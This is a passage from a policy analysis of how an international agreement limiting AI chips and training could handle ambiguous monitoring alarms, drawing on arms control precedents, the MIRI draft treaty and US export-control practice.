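None of the procedures for questions between states reliably ends a dispute. The OPCW's Council still had Sudan's case open more than a year after Sudan answered. In December 2023 the United States declared the consultation about Ukrainian laboratories "completed and closed", as Chalmers and Wingo report, but it had no authority to close the matter for Russia.

Leaving a case open can harm an honest state indefinitely and may suit a cheating one. The IAEA handled this fairly well at Marivan, where it closed one issue without having to clear Iran of everything else. Cuba's complaint against the United States over crop pests also ended, although the final report reached no conclusion. Only North Korea had judged that the United States broke the biological weapons ban, and Chalmers and Wingo think the fair procedure gave the outcome some legitimacy.

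The test ban treaty provides several ways to stop the inspection process. The requesting state can withdraw its request if the explanation satisfies it. Later in the inspection, the team can recommend ending the visit, which stands unless two-thirds of the Council's members reject the recommendation within 72 hours. After an inspection, the Council must consider whether anyone broke the treaty and whether the requesting state abused its right to ask.

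A good rule for closing cases would need at least one outcome between guilt and innocence, such as "unresolved on the available evidence". It should also let members reopen a case if new evidence appears, but not merely because a government repeats its question.

### Dialogue or punishment

How much a procedure can achieve without penalties depends partly on why states break treaties. Chayes and Chayes (1993) argue in *On Compliance* that states tend to keep their agreements, though they admit that nobody can prove this with statistics. For example, Iraq invaded Iran and Kuwait but respected its borders with Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia, and there is no obvious way to turn that into a compliance rate.

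Chayes and Chayes argue that governments can't constantly reassess whether every treaty is worth following, so officials normally follow the existing rule. States also choose which treaties to join and shape them during the negotiations. Within a ministry, anyone who proposes an outright violation has a lot of persuading to do. Chayes and Chayes attribute most non-compliance to unclear rules, limited capacity, or social and economic changes that a government can't control. They regard sanctions as costly, hard to organise and of doubtful effect, and they think a treaty needs only an acceptable overall level of compliance.

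If they are right, a question, technical help or a clearer rule should resolve most cases in a tiered procedure. The later steps would matter less, and threatening an honest state with them could make it less cooperative.

Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, reply that states may comply well because they mostly sign treaties that are easy to keep. In their example, a school board member compares two orchestras, one of which has lost three-quarters of its rehearsals. Both make few mistakes, so she concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the orchestra with fewer rehearsals may have started playing easier music.

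One measure of a treaty's difficulty is its depth, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. In one example, two countries would each charge 100% tariffs without an agreement. As the agreed cuts get deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of cooperating. The threat of two periods of punishment can sustain a 5% cut, but even permanent punishment can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

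On this theory, an honest state would still use the early steps to clear up mistakes, but a state with much to gain from cheating would use them to buy time. A simplified extension of the argument shows how much delay matters:

punishment needed (months) = delay (months) × monthly gain from cheating / (monthly cost of punishment × chance of detection)

Suppose that a cheat gains 3 units a month, loses 2 units a month while being punished, and is certain to be detected. If the procedure takes one month, six weeks of punishment cancels the gain. If it takes six months, the punishment has to last nine months, or 18 if the chance of detection is only 50%. This calculation ignores interest and whatever an undetected cheat gains later.

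The cases in the earlier sections partly fit both theories. Dialogue worked for silo shelters, a missile cover and late destruction of chemical weapons, where governments could fix the problem without giving up much or already intended to fix it. It failed over the 9M729 missile and Iran's undeclared material, which suggests that Downs and colleagues are right about deep agreements. A cap on AI training would probably be a deep agreement, since it would forbid something companies are spending heavily to do.

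Stronger punishment also has drawbacks. The United States responded to the 9M729 missile by leaving the treaty, which removed the limit on both countries. In the tariff example, each side can see what the other has charged, but an ambiguous anomaly may be a technical fault rather than a violation. The heavier the penalty, the more harm a mistaken accusation does. A procedure for a deep agreement therefore needs a fair but limited chance to explain, followed by serious penalties.

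### Abuse and its remedies

A state can also abuse the procedure. At the 2022 meeting on biological weapons, Russia submitted 23 working papers, 13 of which repeated versions of questions it had already asked, along with 184 pages of scanned documents. Some of its evidence was too blurred to read. Chalmers and Wingo worry that small delegations can't check so much material and may accept forgeries or start to doubt genuine documents.

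A government can also keep asking for clarification without saying what would satisfy it, or announce the result in advance. The United States said that a joint statement declaring Russia's questions unresolved was circulating before the 2022 meeting began.

Chalmers and Wingo suggest remedies. A technical secretariat could supply trusted data and set a standard of clarity that governments would have to match. A council could take over an endless exchange between two states and guide it to a conclusion, with help from experts if necessary. Governments could also raise small doubts early and discreetly, before anyone had a public position to defend.

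They are more sceptical about strict rules on which questions and evidence to allow. A state acting in bad faith can follow such rules too, and the rules might make it harder for an honest state to request an inspection. They want the test ban treaty's members to discuss beforehand what they expect clarification to achieve.

Their caution makes sense for evidence, because nobody can predict what will turn out to be useful, but it makes less sense for the form of a question. A treaty could require a party asking a question to name the obligation in doubt and say what kind of answer would settle it. This wouldn't exclude any evidence, but would make it harder to submit dozens of questions with no clear connection to a breach.

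Under the test ban treaty, the council can penalize a state for a frivolous or abusive inspection request by charging it for the preparations, suspending its right to request inspections, or barring it from serving on the council for a time. Chalmers and Wingo note that no such penalties apply to abusive questions. That may be right, because a government with an honest but weak suspicion might not ask if it could be penalized. Letting the council close a question once it has been answered would do less harm than punishing the state that asked it.

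## What AI chip monitoring would flag and what could explain it

Most alarms from AI chip monitoring would probably come from faults, poor records or gaps in the monitors' own data. The methods in current proposals could produce six main kinds of anomaly: a failed or missing attestation, a broken seal or tamper alarm, a chip missing from a count, a slow reply to a location check, power or network readings that don't fit the declared work, and a rerun of declared work that gives a different result. Some of this evidence disappears within days, and some anomalies would require an operator to reveal far more to explain them than others would. An agreement's rules for following up alarms have to account for both.

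### What monitors could use today

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 ways to monitor or control AI chips by how close they are to practical use. On-site inspections and rough power metering are possible now. Checking a chip's location by timing its replies needs engineering work but no new science. Secure meters inside the chip that count its operations and cryptographic proofs of how a company trained a model still need research.

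NVIDIA already sells chips with attestation, but Ansari sees a substantial gap between this commercial version and one that would hold up against a government with physical access to the chip.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) thought that most of the methods they surveyed needed years of research, but that physical access to data centres could often replace them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) compare eight proposals in *How to Catch a GPU*, of which seven include on-site inspectors and only three include rerunning declared work. An early agreement would therefore probably depend heavily on inspectors, with instruments helping them decide which sites to visit.

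### Silent chips, broken seals and missing serial numbers

When an attestation fails, the easiest first step is to request another one. If a network outage or a crash caused the failure, the second attempt will normally succeed. If it doesn't, the monitors should check which part of the message was wrong. A valid signature with an unfamiliar firmware fingerprint suggests a new firmware version. The operator can send its update record, and the manufacturer can confirm that it issued that version. An invalid signature is harder to explain and would justify examining the chip. These remote checks reveal little beyond the chip's identity and firmware version.

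A technician may have broken the seal while replacing a power supply, or the seal's glue may have failed in the heat. Inspectors can compare the repair records with camera footage, but the footage will probably be the first evidence to be lost, because security cameras usually record over old footage.

Electronic tamper sensors could make an accident harder to explain. According to Ansari, one proposed enclosure would wipe its secrets, or permanently blow tiny fuses, if it detected an intrusion. This protects the secrets from a thief, but a hard knock during maintenance might leave an honest operator with a chip that can never attest again. Inspectors would then have to rely on the casing, the footage and the technician's account. Saving the enclosure's last sensor readings before the wipe would help.

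A count compares the serial numbers in a building with a list, so its usefulness depends on the list's accuracy. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, point out that US export records show cumulative shipments, not what a company has on site today. A company that received 1,000 chips and returned 40 for repair would seem to be missing 40. The US government already requires some approved foreign data centres to keep inventory logs and report twice a year, and an agreement could require the same of every declared site.

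A repair receipt may be enough to explain a missing chip. If the chip has moved to another building, the operator can show its serial number on live video. Avellar and Grunewald also want inspectors on site to confirm that the equipment works and check the labels for tampering. A complete inventory would reveal to a rival how much computing power the operator has and where, so inspectors may prefer to check a random sample.

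### A reply that takes too long

A location check measures how long a chip takes to answer a message from a server at a known place. No signal travels faster than light, so the reply time sets a limit on the distance:

greatest possible distance = reply time × speed of light / 2

Light covers about 300 km per millisecond, so if the reply takes 5 milliseconds, the chip is at most 750 km away. If it takes 30 milliseconds, the limit is 4,500 km, which could include several other countries. A quick reply is therefore strong evidence that a chip is nearby, but a slow one is only weak evidence that it has moved, because a congested network or a detour around a damaged cable would also cause a delay.

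The cheapest check is to repeat the measurement at different times and from several servers. The shortest reply time from each server is the one to use, because congestion can lengthen a reply time but can't shorten it. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

If the replies remain slow, Avellar and Grunewald suggest a video check or a site visit. They also note that the method reveals little about chips in transit or in a warehouse, so a chip that doesn't respond may not have been installed yet. Scher and Thiergart point out that location checks could reveal only a chip's general location, which makes them among the least intrusive methods. The checks can't show where a chip was in the past unless someone measured its location at the time.

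### Power and network readings

Tests of power monitoring can help estimate how many false alarms an agreement might face. In April 2026, Ansari knew of no published false-alarm rate for detecting AI training from power use. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, has since reported one from a small test. He clamped a sensor around the supply cable of a single NVIDIA H200 chip and recorded the current while the chip processed questions, generated answers and sat idle, all activities an operator might declare. A computer model trained on these recordings raised an alarm when the current differed from these patterns for several seconds.

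Kimpson's monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, while the chip was idle. At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce about 1,100 false alarms an hour. A single alarm is too few for a reliable estimate, and the test used a much smaller AI model than companies usually run. But even if the true rate were a hundred times lower, 10,000 chips would produce more than 250 false alarms a day, far too many to investigate through letters between governments.

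The reference recordings can also be incomplete. When Kimpson left out recordings of the chip idling and processing questions, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle, even though idling was part of the declared work. The easiest check for this kind of alarm is to compare its timing with the operator's job schedule and, if necessary, make a new recording. The check would reveal when the operator uses its chips and for what type of work, but not the work's content.

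Monitors could also use power readings to account for computing time. Baker and colleagues describe a method that estimates how long the declared work should have taken:

chip-hours accounted for = declared operations / (peak operations per chip-hour × assumed utilisation)

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful work. Suppose an operator runs 1,000 chips for 100 hours at 40% utilisation, but the monitors assume 50%. Its declared work will account for only 80,000 of its 100,000 chip-hours, and the other 20,000 will look like secret computing. Inefficient software could cause this gap without any breach. The weather also has some effect. Meta noticed that training speed varied by 1–2% with the time of day while it trained its Llama 3 models.

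Baker and colleagues suggest basing the efficiency assumption on what operators achieve in practice and helping honest operators become more efficient. Inspectors could also time part of the declared job on a few of the operator's chips, but this test would reveal how efficient the operator's software is, which is commercially sensitive.

Unexpected network traffic could also come from automatic backups or data sent again after a connection fault. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a timestamp and a hash, a short digital fingerprint, for all data entering or leaving a data centre. If the monitors later ask about ten minutes of traffic, the operator can show that its declared work matches the hashes from those minutes. The hashes reveal almost nothing, but the data behind them could include customers' questions, so this check needs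 more protection than a look at the job schedule.

### A rerun that does not match

Suppose an operator declares that eight chips spent Tuesday afternoon answering questions with an approved language model. The monitors choose some of the answers at random and test them with the same model on separate machines. They give the model the operator's answer and check which token (a word or part of a word) it would have chosen at each point, using the same random seed, a number that makes the computer's random choices repeatable. They don't have the model write new answers because one different word near the beginning could change everything after it.

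*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter et al., 2025) tested this method and found that over 98% of tokens matched. The monitors in our example compare 10,000 tokens, so they should expect fewer than 200 differences, but they find 600.

Some differences are normal because computers round their results, and the order in which they add numbers can affect the rounding. A machine that keeps three significant digits calculates 100 + 0.4 as 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But if it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. An AI chip divides large sums among many small circuits, and chips that share a model also combine their partial results. The order of addition depends on the hardware, the software and the batch size, which is the number of questions processed together. The errors are usually tiny, but they can change the answer when two tokens have almost the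 same score.

The effects can be large. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) cites tests in which models answered the same maths problems under 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. Accuracy varied by up to 9% and answer length by up to 9,000 tokens, even though the models always chose the token with the highest score.

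Fortunately, most of this variation isn't random. Cankaya (2026), in *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs*, ran language models on NVIDIA chips and got results that were identical to the last bit when five things stayed the same:

- the model of chip
- the versions of the software
- the number format and the routine that handles it
- the way the chips divided the AI model among themselves
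- the batch size

Different chips of the same model gave identical results, except on a few routines for compressed AI models. Those routines add numbers in whatever order the circuits finish, so repeated runs give different results. An agreement could exclude those routines from monitored work or accept a statistical comparison for them.

Most of the five settings stay fixed while a model is running. The batch size can change constantly, but recording it takes only one number for each step of the calculation. Operators could instead use software that gives the same result at any batch size, but one version slows the main calculations by about 20%. Keeping a log adds much less overhead, but it helps only if the operator starts before anyone asks a question.

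With such a log, the monitors could resolve the 600 differences in this order:

1. They repeat their own test in case a hardware error spoiled it. This is unlikely, since Baker and colleagues cite studies that found at most about 30 memory errors per billion hours of a device's operation.
2. They ask the operator for Tuesday's settings and random seeds.
3. They run the test again with those settings. If the results now match exactly, they close the case.
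4. If the results still differ, they check when the differences began and which chips they affect.
5. If there is no clear pattern, the operator repeats the job on its own chips while an inspector watches.

In this example, the log shows that the operator installed a new software library on Monday but left the old version in its declaration. Cankaya found that major library updates changed a model's internal values by 1–5%, while minor firmware differences had no effect. The monitors run the test with the new library, the results match, and the operator corrects its declaration.

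A software bug would be harder to explain because the operator might not know about it. Karvonen and colleagues describe a bug in Anthropic's service that went unnoticed for weeks. It sometimes prevented the model from choosing the most likely token, and Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English questions. A rerun could have flagged this bug, but Anthropic could not have given an honest explanation until it found the bug.

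The operator might also have used a compressed version of the model to save money. Karvonen and colleagues could detect heavy compression almost perfectly from 300 tokens. Using a compressed model would make the declaration false, but it wouldn't mean the operator had trained a forbidden model. The monitors should therefore say which rule they think the mismatch might concern.

If the operator has no log, the monitors can run the approved model on every permitted combination of chips and software and see how much the results vary. Karvonen and colleagues recommend flagging only results outside that range. A wide range protects honest operators but makes the test less sensitive, which is another reason to require logs.

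The evidence is less complete for training, which matters more for an agreement that caps training runs. Cankaya tested only models answering questions. Baker and colleagues suggest rerunning short segments of training between saved copies of a model, and they note that Google DeepMind trained its first Gemini models on fully repeatable infrastructure. So exact reruns may be possible at large scale, at least for operators that design their systems to allow this from the start.

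### What the operator has to reveal

A rerun requires the model's weights, the numbers it learned during training, which are often a company's most valuable secret. Baker and colleagues propose a trusted cluster, a small group of computers that the monitors supply and operate while the company controls what information leaves the room. The company loads its model onto the cluster, which reports only whether the results match, so the monitors never see the weights. Managed access serves the same purpose in existing treaties.

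If a yes-or-no answer isn't enough, the operator could disclose its software settings and batch sizes, then compact fingerprints of the model's internal values. Karvonen and colleagues were able to use such fingerprints to detect heavy compression from two tokens. Baker and colleagues warn that even a few kilobytes of results might leak an algorithm or some user data, so the operator should disclose more only when a smaller disclosure has failed to settle the question.

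Rival governments would first have to build a cluster that they both trust, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order". Until then, repeating the workload on the operator's own chips while monitors watch may be the best option, although the monitors would have less control over the equipment.

### Which alarms can wait for a letter

The table lists the most urgent anomalies first. The times are rough because an agreement could set how long operators and monitors must keep records.

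| Anomaly | Two innocent causes | Cheapest useful check | How long the evidence lasts | What the check could expose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken seal or tamper alarm | Repair work, or damage from heat or a knock | Compare repair records with camera footage, then examine the casing | Footage for days or weeks, marks until someone replaces the part | Room layout, staff and hardware design |
| Chip missing from a count | Return for repair, or an unrecorded move | Repair receipt or live video of the serial number | Paperwork for years, but the chip could travel abroad within a day | Suppliers and the size of the data centre |
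| Failed or missing attestation | Network outage, or a firmware update not yet on the approved list | New request, then the update record | Until someone resets the chip or reinstalls its firmware | Chip identity and firmware version |
| Rerun that does not match | Unrecorded software update, or a bug | New rerun with the logged settings | While the operator stores the data, perhaps only days | Software settings, efficiency and possibly users' questions |
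| Power or network readings that do not fit | Incomplete reference recordings, or inefficient software | Job schedule, then a new recording | While the monitors keep their recordings | Working patterns and efficiency |
| Slow location check | Congested network, or a damaged cable | Repeat measurements from several servers | Repeatable at any time, but only for the present location | General location |

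Broken seals and missing chips need quick access because the operator holds the evidence and could remove it. An inspector may only need to photograph the seal, collect the footage and read a few serial numbers. The other anomalies are less urgent and can usually be handled by letter, as long as someone preserves the evidence in the meantime.

The data needed for reruns has to be preserved almost automatically. Baker and colleagues suggest that operators might store users' data for only a few days, to protect privacy. An operator with ten days to answer a clarification request, as under the Chemical Weapons Convention, might have deleted the relevant data before it replied. Keeping the data longer would be affordable, since Baker and colleagues estimate that storage adds about 0.01% or less to the cost of running a model. The simplest solution is to block deletion of the sampled data as soon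 as a rerun doesn't match. Data from reruns that match could still be deleted on schedule.

A chip that has stopped reporting should also stay untouched. If a technician reinstalls its firmware, the chip may start working again, but nobody will be able to find out what was wrong.

### One fault, thousands of alarms

Suppose a company installs a firmware update on 20,000 chips overnight, before the monitors have added the new firmware's fingerprint to their approved list. All 20,000 chips will fail attestation, even though they are working properly.

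Treating the alarms as separate pieces of evidence could make cheating look far more likely than it is. With the odds assumed earlier for the silent chip, one alarm means only about a 4% chance of cheating, while five independent alarms would mean about 95%. If one update caused all five, the last four add almost nothing to the first.

Other monitoring methods have the same weakness. A major library update could cause mismatches in every rerun at a company, and a missing reference recording could set off the power monitors whenever chips are idle. The fault could also be on the monitoring side, for example if a certificate expires on the server that checks the attestations.

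The monitors should therefore sort alarms by firmware version, starting time, building and owner before they contact anyone. If the 20,000 failures all involve the same new version, they can send one question about the update and ask the manufacturer to confirm that the update is genuine. Once it does, they can add the new fingerprint to the list and retest all the chips with almost no effort. Any chip that still fails needs a separate explanation.

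Tamper sensors are harder to recheck from a distance. If a faulty batch of sensors set off 20,000 alarms, inspectors couldn't open every cabinet, but they could examine a random sample. If 1% of the alarms had some other cause, a sample of 300 would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. Inspectors should also give priority to any chip whose alarm began before the others or whose sensor came from a different batch, because the common fault may not explain its alarm.

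## Who would ask and who would decide in an AI agreement

The monitors' own checks would probably explain most anomalies, but somebody would have to decide what to do about the rest. Proposals for an AI agreement cover the possible responses in more detail than the question of who could order them. Under the most complete draft, either the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory. US export controls are a better model in one respect, because they have a separate status for firms that officials have been unable to check.

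### Five responses to an ambiguous finding

Baker and colleagues list five responses, from mildest to harshest. They leave open whether the verifier would be a rival government or an international agency.

A clarification request comes first because it is simple and could settle some cases on its own. Baker and colleagues cite a 1985 study that recommended a standing commission of experts to deal with ambiguities "promptly and objectively". The US-Soviet commission of that period sometimes did so, as with the SA-5 radar, but it took about four years to deal with the Minuteman shelters.

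If the answer doesn't resolve the anomaly, the verifier can investigate one company, building or team more thoroughly than it could investigate everyone. Suppose an operator has declared 1,000 segments of work, of which ten are false. Rerunning ten segments at random would catch a false one only about 10% of the time, but rerunning 300 would do so about 97% of the time. The verifier could also interview more employees or point satellites at the site. Baker and colleagues compare this with the IAEA's practice of measuring a nuclear plant's entire inventory again. They add that the burden of such an investigation gives operators a reason to keep their affairs in order. But a cheat could create a harmless anomaly at one site to draw inspectors away from another.

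The verifier might then need methods that would normally be too intrusive. Baker and colleagues would begin by having the company's own employees compare its declarations with what they know. Many of them already have access to the relevant secrets, so this reveals little to a rival. The verifier's staff might read the company's code, but only later. Starting with employees works less well if they are loyal to the company or afraid of it.

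A precautionary pause would assure the verifier that no violation was continuing on the declared chips, but it would do nothing about chips the party had hidden.

Partial penalties, the last response, would make a series of small, ambiguous acts risky. If each act carried a 10% chance of the full penalty, a party that committed ten would have about a 65% chance of being penalized at least once. But an honest operator with ten unexplained faults would face the same risk. Penalizing things an honest operator can avoid, such as missing a deadline or deleting logs, would be fairer.

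Baker and colleagues also suggest that several parties should have to approve any enforcement action, because some monitoring tools could also be used for enforcement. A chip that reports to a foreign verifier might also let that verifier switch it off. Requiring several approvals would make abuse harder, but if the suspected party were one of the required approvers, it could block any action against itself.

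### From a question to an inspection in the MIRI draft

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the November 2025 draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), contains a full procedure for disputes. Any party may raise a concern about another party, including about an ambiguous situation.

Suppose the United States suspects that an undeclared building in China contains thousands of AI chips. It would notify China and inform the agreement's Executive Council and the head of its technical staff. China would have 36 hours to acknowledge the message and five days to clarify the matter.

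The five-day deadline is half of what the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. The drafters chose it because digital developments can spread quickly, and they think it may still be too long. Five days should be enough to find a delivery record or a building plan. But an operator with an undiscovered software bug might be unable to give an honest explanation by then, and the draft does not provide for an interim answer.

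The draft also has no initial step in which one country can question another privately. This matters little between the United States and China, which would be the only Council members at first. But if Brazil had a question for Japan, the United States and China would learn of it immediately.

If the United States found China's answer unconvincing, it could ask the Council for help. The Council could share information, hold closed technical sessions or have the Coalition Technical Body compile more documents. The Technical Body would coordinate chip tracking and monitoring and pass everything it learned to the American and Chinese governments, each of which would also run its own verification effort.

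The United States could also request a challenge inspection if it had credible information about dangerous AI activities. Once the Council approved, China would have to grant access within 24 hours. During that time, officials from a party to the agreement could search people and vehicles leaving the building. Chemical weapons inspectors may not search people or private cars. No party would have to accept more than 20 of these inspections a year.

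The deadlines for clarification and access add up to about six days, short enough to catch a training run that lasts months. But the Council has no deadline for its own decision, so the whole procedure could take much longer.

### A veto over one's own inspection

The Executive Council would have only two members and would act by consensus. MIRI's May 2026 *Summary* of the draft suggested that the Council could serve as a "neutral arbitrator" in disputes. It can't be neutral in a dispute between its own members, though it might be in one between other countries, such as Brazil and Japan.

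China could block the inspection of the suspicious building by withholding its agreement, because the draft doesn't stop a Council member from voting on its own case. It could also veto decisions by the technical body. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the inspected state has no vote, and the inspection goes ahead unless 31 of the Executive Council's 41 members vote to stop it.

An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, did not have this problem. It accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* and has the same deadlines for answers and access but a very different council.

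| | Earlier version | November 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the Executive Council | The five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states | The United States and China, with others possible later |
| Approval of a challenge inspection | A majority of the Council | Consensus |
| Can the inspected state block it alone? | No | Yes, if it is on the Council |
| Who approves the inspectors | The inspected state and the requesting state | The same |
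| Who sees the data on declared training runs | The agency's staff, and all parties if the agency finds a violation | The technical body and the American and Chinese governments |

If an inspection needed eight of 15 votes, the United States, Britain and France could approve one in China with the support of five elected members, and China and Russia could approve one in the United States with the support of six. The two leading AI powers would both be reluctant to take that risk. MIRI's researchers defend the smaller council on the grounds that it reflects who leads in AI and that the agreement would be easier to change if fewer states had to consent.

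The earlier version has its own weakness, because a state could stall by rejecting inspectors. Both texts call for lists of approved inspectors, which would help if a state couldn't reject everyone listed after a request arrived.

The veto matters less than it may seem, because no voting rule could force China or the United States to open a military base, and inspectors would already be present at declared data centres, where the MIRI draft requires continuous monitoring. But the voting rule determines whether refusing an inspection counts as a breach. Under the draft, a Council member that vetoed an inspection would not be in breach, because it would only be using its vote.

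The United States' options after a veto are more worrying. The draft lets any single party take "Protective Actions" if it has credible evidence that someone is developing superintelligence in violation of the agreement. These actions could include cyber sabotage, seizing chips or a military attack on a data centre. They are meant to be a last resort, and except in emergencies a party should first try measures such as sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. The draft also presumes that anyone who exceeds the training limits without authorisation is trying to build superintelligence. A party therefore doesn't have to prove intent, but the presumption would also cover an operator that had merely miscounted its computing operations.

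The Council would review each of these actions afterwards. It acts by consensus, so an attacking state that was a member could block a finding against itself. The United States could therefore bomb the building on its own authority but couldn't inspect it without China's consent. A tiered procedure should make milder steps easier to take than harsher ones.

The drafters hope that short deadlines will persuade governments to wait for a ruling, and they point out that no agreement can prevent a state from defending itself. Both points are reasonable, but a suspicious government would have a much better reason to wait if it could count on an inspection.

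### A status for firms that officials could not check

American officials already deal with ambiguous findings about exported technology, including AI chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency, runs end-use checks to confirm that a foreign buyer is genuine and is using the goods as declared. It can run these checks before licensing a sale or after delivery.

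Some checks fail without showing that anyone has broken the rules. The foreign government may refuse to schedule a visit, or the buyer may be unable to produce the goods. In a 2013 rule, BIS explained that it might then have no basis for adding the buyer to its Entity List, particularly if the buyer's own conduct had not caused the failure. Exports to firms on that list are subject to strict licensing.

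BIS uses the Unverified List for such cases. Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists* explains that a firm can be listed if BIS can't complete a check satisfactorily for reasons outside the US government's control. Exporters can then no longer supply the firm under licence exceptions, which allow some sales without an individual licence. For sales that need no licence at all, the firm must first sign a statement. According to the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations, the statement commits the firm to cooperate with checks, account fully for the goods and hand over export records. The firm can come off the list once BIS has verified that it is legitimate and reliable.

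In October 2022, BIS added time limits for cases in which a foreign government was preventing a check. After 60 days, BIS would start the process of putting the firm on the Unverified List, and after another 60 days without a check, it would start moving the firm to the Entity List. A rule of the same date, BIS (2022), made a host government's sustained lack of cooperation a possible ground for adding a firm to the Entity List. It also removed nine Chinese parties from the Unverified List because BIS had verified them.

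That December, after the Chinese government had allowed more checks, BIS took about 25 more Chinese firms off the list. It moved nine Russian firms, whose sites its officials couldn't visit, to the Entity List. The time limits seem to have encouraged cooperation from China but not from Russia, which was already under heavy sanctions and had less to lose.

The Unverified List has several features that the treaties in earlier sections mostly lack. It gives officials an option between finding a firm guilty and clearing it, imposes a moderate burden, and offers the firm a clear way to get off the list. The 2022 time limits also keep a case from staying open indefinitely. The main objection is that a firm can suffer for its government's behaviour. BIS recognised this problem in 2013 but accepted it in 2022 to gain leverage over foreign governments. An AI agreement could reduce the unfairness by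 applying unverified status to a particular site or batch of chips, so that the operator's other data centres could continue as normal.

BIS also investigates the case, judges it and imposes the consequences. That is normal in domestic regulation, but China would probably not accept an American list as the verdict of a joint agreement, and it could easily respond with its own list.

A successful check can be misleading too. According to Avellar and Grunewald, US prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro in 2026 with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The prosecutors allege that the scheme involved showing inspectors dummy servers with the right labels and serial numbers, and that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald therefore recommend confirming the identity of everyone who accompanies the inspectors.

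Avellar and Grunewald also propose choosing chips at random and giving their owners 24 to 48 hours to send them to a nearby American embassy or consulate. A late or missing chip would lead to further investigation or an inspection. This would be cheaper than sending inspectors abroad, though an agreement between rivals would need a neutral place to receive the chips. To make up for the shortage of government staff, they would let accredited private auditors do much of the checking, but the United States has no system for accrediting them yet.

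The pending Chip Security Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed unanimously in March 2026, could produce many more findings for BIS to interpret.

### What the US-China channel could carry

The channel for AI-related incidents that the United States and China agreed to set up in September 2026 could be a starting point for something more cooperative. Such a channel is well suited to urgent messages, such as a warning about a dangerous AI system or an assurance that a cyberattack was not deliberate. But agreeing to talk about incidents doesn't oblige either government to declare its chips or answer questions about them. The Shenzhen meeting in November does not seem to have changed this.

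The two governments could use the channel for technical questions, but each would need engineers who could interpret an attestation log. They would also have to agree on a format for questions and on how to protect company data, and they would need declarations to check the answers against. If China had never declared a data centre, the United States couldn't sensibly ask why some of the chips there had stopped reporting.

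MIRI describes a plausible order for building this up. The two countries would first set up secure communication between their senior AI and cybersecurity officials, then periodically exchange information about their most consequential AI systems and the hardware behind them. They would also notify each other before major training runs. Officials could ask about a gap in a notification long before any treaty gave them the right to inspect a building.

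Even so, the parties would probably do better to keep compliance questions separate from incident reports, as the United States and Russia did with their warnings of missile launches. A government might hesitate to report an accident if it expected the other side to treat the report as evidence of a breach. A second communication line between technical staff would cost very little.

### Two governments, a secretariat or a mixture

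A purely bilateral commission would be the quickest to create. It would involve the two countries that matter most and expose sensitive information to fewer people. Two governments can also agree on a very specific technical procedure without persuading dozens of others, as happened with the Trident cover. Supporters can fairly argue that both countries would insist on making their own judgements anyway.

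A bilateral agreement also doesn't have to give each side a veto over inspections. Under New START, neither government needed the commission's approval to use its 18 inspections a year. The MIRI draft could treat its limit of 20 the same way. Alternatively, an inspection could go ahead unless both Council members voted to stop it, which would require the requesting state to change its mind. The annual limit would prevent either side from using inspections to harass the other constantly.

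A bilateral commission stops working when one side stops attending, as Russia did, and it has no neutral body to tell other countries whose account is correct. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China could order an inspection of a data centre in France or Malaysia, and the host country would have no vote. Governments that resented this might be slow to join.

The main argument for an international secretariat is the IAEA's record of routine questions and visits. Outsiders would also trust a secretariat's findings more than a rival's intelligence, and a secretariat could keep a technical record through a political crisis.

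But an international agency would take time to build. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* notes that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty could rely on an agency that had existed for more than a decade. An AI treaty would have to create one. The new agency would need AI engineers, many of whom work for the companies it would be checking. The United States and China might also refuse to let international staff near their best models or military data centres. Funding is another weak point, as it is for the OPCW. Under the MIRI draft, the Council's two members alone would fund the technical body, so either could cripple it by not paying.

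In a mixed model, technical staff from the two countries, preferably with some from elsewhere, could recheck data, send questions and visit declared sites on their own authority. The governments would decide whether anyone had broken the agreement and decide on any penalties. Staff could then resolve ordinary faults quickly, and neither government would have to accept a foreign verdict on its conduct.

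The decision to inspect an undeclared site is harder to assign, because neither the suspect nor the accuser should make it alone. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) mentions the possibility of requiring approval from an international judge appointed with the host country's consent. The host could then influence the choice of judge but not the decision in a particular case. A judge could also examine secret intelligence without showing it to a large council. A host might refuse to accept any judge, so the parties should appoint judges and name substitutes before the agreement takes effect.

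Scher considers the design of the verification body more a political question than a technical one. On the merits, the mixed model with a judge looks best, because it keeps routine questions away from politicians and prevents a suspect from vetoing its own inspection. If the United States and China wouldn't accept a judge, an annual quota of inspections that neither side could refuse would be next best. The United States accepted such a quota with Russia for more than a decade, but it has never had a comparable arrangement with China.

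## A worked procedure for an AI chip agreement

An AI chip agreement could settle most anomalies within about a week, without accusing anybody, if every step had a short deadline and the equipment in question stayed frozen until then. The procedure below is illustrative, and its deadlines, voting rules and success rates are assumptions unless a source is named. In it, engineers from the United States, China and a few other countries do the monitoring, the American and Chinese governments meet in a consultative commission, and a council of 15 states makes the political decisions.

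### Six steps

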